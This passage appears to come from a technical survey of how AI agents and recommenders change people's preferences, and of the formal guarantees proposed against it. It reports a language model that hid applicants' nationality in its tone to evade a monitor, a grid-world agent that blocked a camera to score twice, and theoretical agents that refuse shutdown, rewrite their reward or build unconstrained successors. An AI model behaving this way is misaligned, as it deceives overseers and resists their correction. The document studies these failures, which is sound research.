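A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a reader's interest is 60% in cats and 40% in news. Each post adds 0.3 percentage points to her interest in its topic, and the two shares are then rescaled to total 100%. After 1,000 posts, a feed that always shows her current favourite topic raises her interest in cats to about 98%. A feed that picks topics at random lowers it to about 50.5% on average. Both feeds change her interests, though neither selects posts for that purpose.

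In a world like this, better recommendations cause more drift. Krueger and others had proposed a different remedy, moving each network to a new group of users at every step. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the experiment, this slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

The simulation assumes that people grow fonder of whatever they see, so it isn't evidence that real preferences are unstable. But it shows that if they are, removing the incentive to influence them isn't enough to prevent influence.

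### Penalizing shifts in preferences

Designers can instead aim for a bounded-effect claim, which states a limit on how much preferences change, whatever the cause. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues try to predict before deployment the changes a recommender would cause, then train it to cause fewer of them.

They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$, so that the item's value to the user is $u_t^{\top} x_t$. Because $u_t$ can't be observed, a neural network estimates it from the user's past choices, and an assumed rule for how people choose converts the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. The researchers train the network so that these predictions match real choices. They can then simulate the same user with a different recommender, one choice at a time.

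They don't try to say which changes are bad. They pick some "safe" preferences as a reference and measure how far the recommender departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

This is the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, minus their value under reference preferences. One reference is her initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues use as a stand-in for natural change. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see all content and choose freely from it, but no such person exists to supply data.

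The penalized recommender scores the items users choose by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have under random recommendations. It maximizes the equally weighted sum of these three scores.

To test the method, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences lie on a circle and start near 130°. Users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle, so a recommender can gain by moving them there. The dataset contained 10,000 interaction histories of 10 steps each. With full access to the simulated users, the recommenders earned:

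| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would originally have placed no value on. The short-sighted recommender didn't plan ahead, but it still pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both references. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30% for the long-horizon recommender.

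Random recommendations also shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders, so a random feed is a convenient baseline but isn't neutral, as in the cat enthusiast example.

The measure $D$ can also miss changes because it compares preferences only for the items the user picked. If someone picks only sports videos and gradually loses all interest in news, $D$ may be zero.

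### Influence budgets

A penalty discourages change without setting a maximum. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, proposes explicit limits. For a baseline policy $\pi_0$, the gap at time $t$ is the distance between the average preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

A policy is acceptable only if it stays within a cumulative budget $B$ and a limit $\delta_{\max}$ at each step:

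$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t.$$

Suppose preferences lie on a 100-point political scale, the budget is 50 and the limit per step is 2 points. A shift of half a point that lasts 100 steps uses up the budget, as does a shift of 2 points that lasts 25 steps. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes, unless they happen near the end. A system could leave the user alone until the last step, then shift her preferences by 2 points, using only 2 of its 50.

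Kanwal and Tran introduce the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at each step. A system could open the whole 2-point gap in one step. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the previous one.

Using averages is a more serious weakness. A feed that is equally likely to move a reader 30 points left or right leaves her average position unchanged, so it satisfies both limits even though it is certain to change her politics drastically. Comparing the whole distributions, as the earlier definition of a bounded-effect claim does, would avoid this problem.

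Kanwal and Tran offer these limits as a starting point and leave open the distance measure, the baseline and the values of $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$. A system that exactly copies the baseline satisfies both limits, since every gap is then zero. But Kanwal and Tran don't prove that a system can meet the limits while doing something more useful than the baseline.

### How small effects add up

The following bound, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how small a limit on the influence at each step would have to be to keep people safe.

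The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that, given the same history of cognitive states, the distribution of a person's next cognitive state with the agent running is always within $\delta$ of what it would be under inaction:

$$\text{TV}\big(P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_0,\dots,\theta_t, \pi),\ P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_0,\dots,\theta_t, \pi_{\text{noop}})\big) \le \delta.$$

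Then over $H$ steps, including the state after the last action,

$$\text{TV}\big(P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_H \mid \pi),\ P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_H \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\big) \le 1-(1-\delta)^H.$$

The proof compares two copies of the person who start in the same state, one with the agent and one without. If two distributions are within $\delta$ of each other, we can draw from both so that the results match with probability at least $1-\delta$. We do this at each step for as long as the copies match, so they match for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. An event can happen to one copy and not the other only if they differ at some step, so its probabilities with and without the agent differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^H$.

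With $\delta = 0.001$, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | More than 0.99 |

To keep the difference below 0.05 over 1,000 steps, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00005.

No tighter bound follows from the same premise. Suppose a reader would never join a cult if left alone, but each recommendation has a 0.1% chance of making her join for good. After 1,000 recommendations, the chance that she has joined is exactly $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A proof of a smaller effect would need another premise, such as that people tend to recover.

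The premise is also stronger than it looks, because it compares the agent with a world in which it has *never* acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that point on isn't enough. Suppose a fitness app sends a message that persuades someone to join a running club, then sends nothing more, and the club gradually makes her love running. The message itself doesn't change her preferences, and the app does nothing afterward, so each step passes the weaker test with $\delta = 0$, even though she would never have taken up running without the app.

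Total variation also does not measure the size of a change. If someone's liking for jazz would certainly be 5.00 out of 10 without the agent and 5.01 with it, the distance is 1, the maximum. Designers who care about size could use a distance that measures how far preferences move. For example, if each step moves them by at most 0.01 points and earlier shifts neither grow nor fade, 1,000 steps move them by at most 10 points.

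### Measuring preferences that nobody can see

Using the trajectory bound requires showing that $\delta$ is small, which would take an enormous experiment even if preferences could be observed. A standard test with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 3.9 million people in each group to tell a 50% chance of some change from a 50.1% chance. For a difference of 0.00005, it would need about 1.6 billion people in each group. The premise also has to hold for every history, including rare ones.

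In practice, researchers see clicks or survey answers, which may not reveal a change in preferences. Suppose two groups of readers get the same test articles, one after a month with the agent and the other after a month without it. If they click differently, something about them has changed, but their preferences may still differ in ways the articles don't reveal even if they click alike. The difference in clicks is therefore at most as large as the difference in the readers' cognitive states, so it gives a lower limit on the agent's effect, while a safety proof needs an upper limit.

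Inferring preferences from clicks requires an assumption about how people choose. If a reader starts clicking on more political headlines, she may have become more interested in politics, or she may have started to trust the site. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates remained fairly accurate when this assumption was somewhat wrong, but they could check this only because they had programmed the simulated users themselves.

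Their results also show how an estimate can be useful for comparing systems but unsafe as a guarantee. For the long-horizon recommenders that they trained on simulated choices from the learned user model, the sums of the three scores were:

| Recommender | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalized | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The estimates rank the two recommenders correctly, but the large error is for the harmful one and makes it look better than it is.

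Asking people directly has its own problems, because a survey can affect their answers. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the two descriptions were equivalent.

### How stable human opinions are

Experiments on persuasion offer some evidence about whether political opinions are as stable as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest. The largest recent set is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

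In the first two experiments, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, while world-class debaters raised it by about 8. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

These systems had instructions to persuade, so the results show that opinions are manipulable. They don't directly show that opinions are unstable, because opinions that yield to deliberate persuasion may still withstand incidental influence. But the way the systems persuaded people is relevant to stability. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra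 coaching. An ordinary chatbot answering a policy question also produces many claims quickly, so it might move opinions in the same way without any instruction to persuade.

Smaller effects appear even without such an instruction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had voice conversations with a language model that took one side of an issue in one condition, took the opposite side in another, and was non-directive in a third. Compared with a control group, the non-directive conversations shifted opinions by 0.37 points (p = 0.011), about as much as one of the one-sided conditions (0.38 points) and less than the other (0.96 points).

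*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 31% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking to one that always disagreed with them. This is weak evidence because the study had only 83 participants, and all of them talked to a chatbot, so some might have changed their minds without one.

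Changing an opinion doesn't necessarily harm anyone. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with each other before giving their views. About 44% of those who discussed the issues with a model said it had changed their views, and the overall shifts resembled those in the polls. If discussion of that kind is good for people, these results are compatible with stability, which rules out only harmful side effects. But they count against any claim that such conversations barely affect opinions.

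*Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarized. The experiment is a rare comparison with a real inaction policy, but it doesn't separate side effects from the results of an incentive, because Facebook selects posts partly for engagement.

The best evidence for stability is that the effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new donation.

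But people may talk to the same assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Suppose the effect shrinks by the same proportion each month, leaving 1.9 of 12.9 points after ten months, and a new conversation on the same issue adds another 12.9 points every month. The total would then approach 74 points. This is too high to be a forecast, since someone who already agrees with a proposal has less room to move. But it shows that an effect that mostly disappears within a year can still become large if the conversations continue.

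## From the optimal policy to the trained agent

Most of the theorems so far describe optimal policies for a stated objective, but engineers release a trained neural network. Training stops short of the optimum and covers only some of the situations the network will meet. People or programs also usually choose among several trained networks. Any of these can lead a network to influence people in ways that a proof about the optimal policy seemed to exclude.

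### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Suppose training produces a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Suppose also that influencing people costs the agent reward, so that whenever the policy influences someone, a harmless alternative would have earned at least $\Delta$ more. If the policy influences someone with probability $p$, switching to the harmless alternatives would raise its expected reward by at least $p\Delta$. No switch can raise it by more than $\varepsilon$, so

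$$p \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

A recommender within 0.1 points of the optimum, for which influence costs 2 points, therefore influences someone at most 5% of the time.

The argument works only if influencing people makes the agent do worse on its objective. A no-incentive claim establishes that the agent gains nothing by influencing people, but this is compatible with $\Delta = 0$, in which case the bound places no limit on influence. To get a limit this way, designers have to penalize influence, which requires measuring it.

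Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses the same argument for corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. His agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task makes up for a safety failure. In the one-step case, the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most

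$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned total score, and the three $\Delta$s are the margins by which the failures lower the total. With margins of 10, 5 and 2 and both errors at 0.01, the probability is at most 4%.

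Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories, which an average over test cases can't provide.

The multi-step version of the theorem has a stricter condition, that each margin exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and $B_{\max}$ is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The third margin is at most the smallest of those weights, so the condition can hold only if $8\gamma < 1-\gamma$, or $\gamma < 1/9$. An agent with such a low $\gamma$ does very little planning. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when $\gamma$ is one half or more, but the theorem as he states it doesn't cover such agents.

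His definition does not include changes of preferences among the failures. Designers could add a measure of someone's preferences to the score for irreversible effects, but that score compares expected values, so it would miss an action equally likely to move her politics left or right.

### Goals that match the reward only in training

A network can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralization, it pursues something that was correlated with reward during training but is not in other situations.

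Suppose engineers train the novelty-seeking robot in a simulated house without windows, where new scenes appear only when the occupants move things. The occupants follow a fixed script, so the robot can't change what they want, and a missing path proves that it has no incentive to. The robot may have learned to look for new scenes or for people who are moving things, since both goals fit this training equally well.

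In a real house with a window onto a busy street, a trained robot's behavior depends on what it learned to look for. A robot that looks for new scenes watches the street and leaves its owners alone, as an optimal policy for the reward would if the street were the best source of novelty. A robot that looks for people moving things ignores the street, and it would do better at its learned goal if its owners came to enjoy redecorating. A proof that the optimal policy leaves the owners alone would be correct, but it wouldn't describe the second robot.

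The two robots behaved identically throughout training, so the training record contains nothing to distinguish them. In Nayebi's bound, cases like this make the largest error much harder to control than the average error.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which comes from a badly specified reward, from failures to generalize. Reward hacking can happen even if a network generalizes perfectly. The robot example shows that a network can also fail to generalize when its reward is well specified, so fixing the reward does not solve this problem.

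### Selection by an outer loop

A network that has learned exactly what its training rewarded may also have been shaped by a second process with a different objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when that second process selects among short-sighted learners. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience.

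One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step than cooperating. But an agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −0.5. Cooperating is like hooking the news app's reader, since both give up a little reward now to reach a state with higher reward later. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

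The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many populations now learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement. Each learner's own training still rewarded defection, but habitual cooperators had higher scores when learners were selected for copying, because each benefited from its own earlier cooperation.

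Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop looked no further ahead and selection took place after every step, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could make the same mistake without an outer loop. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point.

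### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Suppose half the learners cooperate. Their average rewards are:

| Learner | Stays in one environment | Moves at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always defects | −0.5 | 0 |

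Selection therefore favours cooperators in the first column and defectors in the second. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. With swapping, Q-learning also no longer cooperated most of the time in any run.

The remedy failed in their simulated recommender, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reused. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved the recommenders' accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused less drift than recommenders trained without selection, so a test on weak systems would not have revealed the problem. Swapping made no significant difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues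 think this is because the groups of users become less alike, so the best recommendations for one group no longer suit the next.

These were tiny networks in simulations that the researchers built to contain the incentive, so they don't show how often it appears in practice. But many companies have an outer loop of some kind. A company might train ten recommenders to maximize clicks on the next post, try each for three months and keep the one with the most clicks. The proof that a one-step horizon gives no incentive to change readers would still apply to each training run, but choosing between the recommenders by their three-month totals would create that incentive.

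The same problem can affect an unsupervised reward. When a language model is trained on its own confidence, users' reactions don't affect its reward. But if the company trains several versions and releases the one whose test users come back most often, those reactions influence which version is released. Choosing once among ten versions applies much less selection pressure than thousands of training updates, but a proof about the training reward doesn't limit the effect of that choice.

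### Foresight supplied by an overseer

Short-sighted learners avoid some harmful plans because they don't plan ahead, but this also makes them less useful. MONA compensates by adding an overseer's approval to the immediate reward. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects each action to be later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, in a simulated loan office. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

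With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but called the same finances a cause for concern when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". Changing the nationality labels greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but didn't affect the MONA model's. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

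The result depended on where the approval came from. In another version, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. A human approver who judges a message by how the conversation turned out could reintroduce influence in the same way, if the message worked by changing the person who replied.

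In a small grid world, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent planned. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. An agent that planned one step ahead with a good forecast pushed in a single box, as intended. With noisier forecasts, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

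Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to influence how the overseer judges the current step. If the overseer is a user who rates each reply after reading it, the agent can gain by changing her mind with the reply itself, as when influenced Bob rates the content that influenced him. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, but even a single persuasive message may be too large.

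They also warn that MONA only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding schemes that take several steps, and doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will avoid them. If developers have given a model a "character" by other means, that character may lead it to pursue schemes its reward never encouraged. If a company selected among MONA agents by their total approval over a year, this outer loop of selection could favour the ones that had changed their overseers.

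### An agent in a sealed room

Some theorems cover learning as well as optimal behaviour, in very general environments. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

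The agent maximizes its reward for the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards, so nothing it could bring about outside would increase them.

However, an agent acts on its beliefs, so it also has to *learn* that outside events won't affect its reward. It starts with a large set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities from experience. For some episodes it hands control to a human mentor, with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn from doing so. If $p_i$ is the probability of this in episode $i$, then

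$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2 < \infty,$$

because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and can't go on expecting to learn a lot. The agent relies on its mentor less and less, and in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. These results require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the possibilities the agent considers.

The safety result also holds only in the limit. In the extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) conclude that the agent's model eventually includes the fact that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward, so the agent has no incentive to shape that world. This requires a further formal assumption, which they examine empirically, and a prior that restricts how much information a model can store. The result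 gives no bound on how long the agent will take to learn this, and Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "not remotely tractable".

The proof also doesn't cover the operator, the person the agent can influence most easily. She is inside the room and types the reward, so an agent that could make her more generous before the episode ended would gain by doing it. Cohen and colleagues include a human in the loop because nobody knows how to program a reward for tasks such as constructing good arguments, and they write that having one isn't a safety measure.

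They say that for simple tasks, a program could give the rewards instead. The reward would then no longer depend on the operator's ratings, but her replies could still affect what the program scores. Whatever the source of the reward, when she eventually left the room she would keep any opinions she had acquired there.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is wary of anything unprecedented. The agent assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that they could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that a novel scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might reduce them a lot.

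The agent normally takes whichever action maximizes its expected reward. It gives control to a trusted mentor whenever it estimates its own future reward at −1 or below. It also does so at random, so that it can learn from the mentors, with a probability of $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Each time, the mentor keeps control for a number of steps that grows slowly with $t$.

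Their capability theorem states that the agent's prospects eventually match or exceed those of its best mentor at almost every step. One term in the bound on the average squared shortfall is $6(L+1)^2/T^{1/3}$ after $T$ steps. The shortfall cannot exceed 1, so with $L = 1{,}000$ the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken more than $10^{20}$ steps. The agent may do better than the bound guarantees.

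For the safety theorem, let $E$ be an event that a program can detect in the agent's history, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If $E$ has never happened, the agent can't rule out environments in which $E$ leads to a reward of $-L$ forever. The shorter the program for $E$, the more probable those environments are. If their probability just after $E$ is $q$, the agent's expected reward is at most

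$$1 - (L+1)q.$$

This is −1 or less when $q$ is at least $2/(L+1)$, and the mentor then takes over. With $L = 1{,}999$, a probability of 0.1% is enough. It follows that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor does.

Each additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ that designers need, which multiplies the wait for an informative capability bound by about 64. The method can therefore guarantee protection against events with very short descriptions, but longer descriptions require a much longer wait.

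### Preference change as the forbidden event

Neither theorem depends on who computes the reward, so both would cover an unsupervised agent. It would be very useful if $E$ could be "the agent changes a person's preferences".

The first obstacle is that $E$ has to be decidable from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. A person's preferences don't appear in that history, and readers who click on the same things may want different things, so no program that reads only the clicks can be right about all of them. A single history also doesn't show what a reader would have wanted without the agent, so even if the program detects a change, it can't determine whether the agent caused it.

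Designers could use a measurable substitute that a short program can check, such as "the reader's answer to a weekly survey has moved by more than 10 points". But the agent observes that answer only after her opinion has moved. The theorem then guarantees that a mentor takes control once the answer arrives, which may be valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that the survey will never show such a shift. The agent would be averse to actions it expected to lead to one, but it wouldn't be barred from taking them.

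To prevent the event itself, $E$ has to describe something the agent *does*, such as showing one reader ten outrage articles in a row or sending a political message to a child. Such rules are useful, but someone has to know beforehand which actions change people.

The mentors cause a further difficulty. The theorem protects only against events that the mentors avoid, and a human mentor who talks to people will sooner or later change what somebody wants. After that the protection weakens. If the optimizing policy triggers $E$ for the $n$th time, then

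$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors must be responsible for the first 36 occurrences, but the agent may cause the 37th. Such a bound suits a rule against something that should never happen, but it suits influence poorly, because ordinary conversation influences people all the time and the harm can come from many small, familiar steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may refuse a harmless action that no mentor has taken. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor could be unable to stop it.

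### Reward maximizers that can't be corrected

Nayebi's paper also contains negative results about general environments. Proposition 1 concerns worlds where the agent can switch itself off for zero reward, or rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Some catastrophic states in these worlds also give positive reward. An optimal agent in such a world refuses to shut down if continuing earns more reward, and rewrites its reward if it can.

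The third part of the result, which he calls catastrophic manipulation, adds a valuable resource that the agent can reach only by way of the catastrophic states. The optimal policy then goes through them. (This part seems to need a world without the rewriting action, since an agent that can give itself the larger constant has no use for the resource.)

"Manipulation" here means steering the world into bad states, whether or not anyone's mind changes. But the argument also applies to preferences if changing a person's tastes is the only way to reach a large reward, as in the redecorating example. Like that example, the proposition refutes a claim about *every* environment but does not determine what happens in a given one.

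### What undecidability rules out

Nayebi also proves that no program can always determine correctly, for an arbitrary agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no program can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. For any program $P$, one can build an agent that does nothing while $P$ runs and misbehaves if $P$ stops. A perfect safety checker could then determine whether any given $P$ stops, which Turing showed is impossible. The same proof works if the misbehaviour is showing Bob conspiracy content.

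The theorem rules out a checker that works for *all* agents, but it doesn't rule out a safety proof for a particular agent. For example, an agent that prints "hello" and then stops for good will never show Bob anything else, and the proof takes one line. Similarly, mathematicians often prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for every program.

In any reliable system of logic, some safe agents have no proof of safety. If every safe agent had one, a checker could alternate between searching for a proof and simulating the agent to look for a violation. One of the searches would always succeed, so the checker would solve the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given agent is safe. However, designers can discard an agent whose safety they can't prove and build one whose structure makes a proof possible. Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents in this way,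 but thinks people are unlikely to do it.

Trained networks are hard to verify for a different reason. If a network has a fixed amount of memory and its environment is finite, the question is decidable, because a checker could in principle try every possibility. But there are far too many possibilities to try, and nobody arranged the network's billions of parameters to allow a shorter proof.

Nayebi instead proposes checking a limited number of steps. He states that a randomized program can quickly decide whether an agent has *zero* probability of misbehaving within those steps, without revealing private data. Taken literally, this seems too strong. An agent that tosses 100 coins and misbehaves only if they all land heads isn't safe by this definition, but no feasible number of test runs would expose it. Inspecting the code might, but an agent could instead guess a solution to a hard logic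 puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is correct. A fast test that worked for every agent could then determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no fast method can do that.

Sampling can support a weaker claim. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without misbehaving, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.1% of such runs. But testing for influence on preferences this way requires either 3,000 people or a program that simulates how people's preferences change, and a way to tell after each run whether influence occurred.

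## Deciding which influence is unintended

Even a test that detected every change in people's preferences wouldn't show which changes were unintended. Maths tutors and therapists change people on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and that health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A theorem that ruled out all influence would rule out these intended influences too.

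Carroll and colleagues describe a case where it is harder to tell what counts as help. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can respect what she wanted then or what she wants now, but not both. If it eased her worries about her health because contented users give higher ratings, she may be truly satisfied with the result, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

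### When a person's possible selves disagree

Call a person in one particular cognitive state a self. Each self can score a whole policy:

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \mid \pi\big].$$

The same $\theta$ is used to evaluate every step, even when the person is in a different cognitive state. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every self the person could become. Bob's situation is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the agent never to show him conspiracy content, while influenced Bob wants the agent always to show it.

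Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. When tired, she objects to nudges as strongly as natural Bob objects to conspiracy content. Once energised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Yet many people would say the agent should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

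If those verdicts are right, any rule that uses only the formal model must get one of the two cases wrong, because it has to treat them alike. A definition of "unintended influence" that refers only to states, rewards and transitions has the same problem.

The verdict on Diana is open to dispute, since nudging someone who wants to be left alone is paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues rate the nudging policy as hard to assess and doing nothing as roughly acceptable. But the argument requires only one pair of stories with the same numbers and different right answers, so Diana could instead be a feverish patient who refuses her medicine and later thanks the nurse for insisting.

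A better objection is that the model doesn't record that conspiracy content misleads Bob, while exercise doesn't mislead Diana. Including this would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to elicit everything morally relevant from people and put it into a reward function. Both points seem right. Designers can add facts about deceit, health or consent to the model, but somebody has to decide which of these facts matter before anyone can prove that a system avoids unintended influence.

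### Eight ways to choose who judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores they use:

| Objective | What it maximizes | Influence it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's current preferences | Any change that raises later scores enough | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Every step's score by the preferences the person ends up with | Any change that makes the last self approve | Converts Bob even at a horizon of 1 |
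| Initial reward | Every step's score by the preferences the person starts with | Changes that come from serving the original self | Can make people miserable, or keep them as they are |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score by the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Changes that come from serving those preferences | Gives up on improving on natural change, and still permits clickbait |
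| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that don't influence the person | None | Rules out teaching, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present step's score by current preferences | Side effects of whatever scores best now | Permits clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step's score by preferences that designers consider correct | Whatever those preferences favour | Somebody has to choose them |
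| ParetoUD | No single score, but every self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Changes that no self rates below inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

Under simplifying assumptions, several of these match existing methods. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. Path-specific objectives resemble natural shifts reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is an example of privileged reward.

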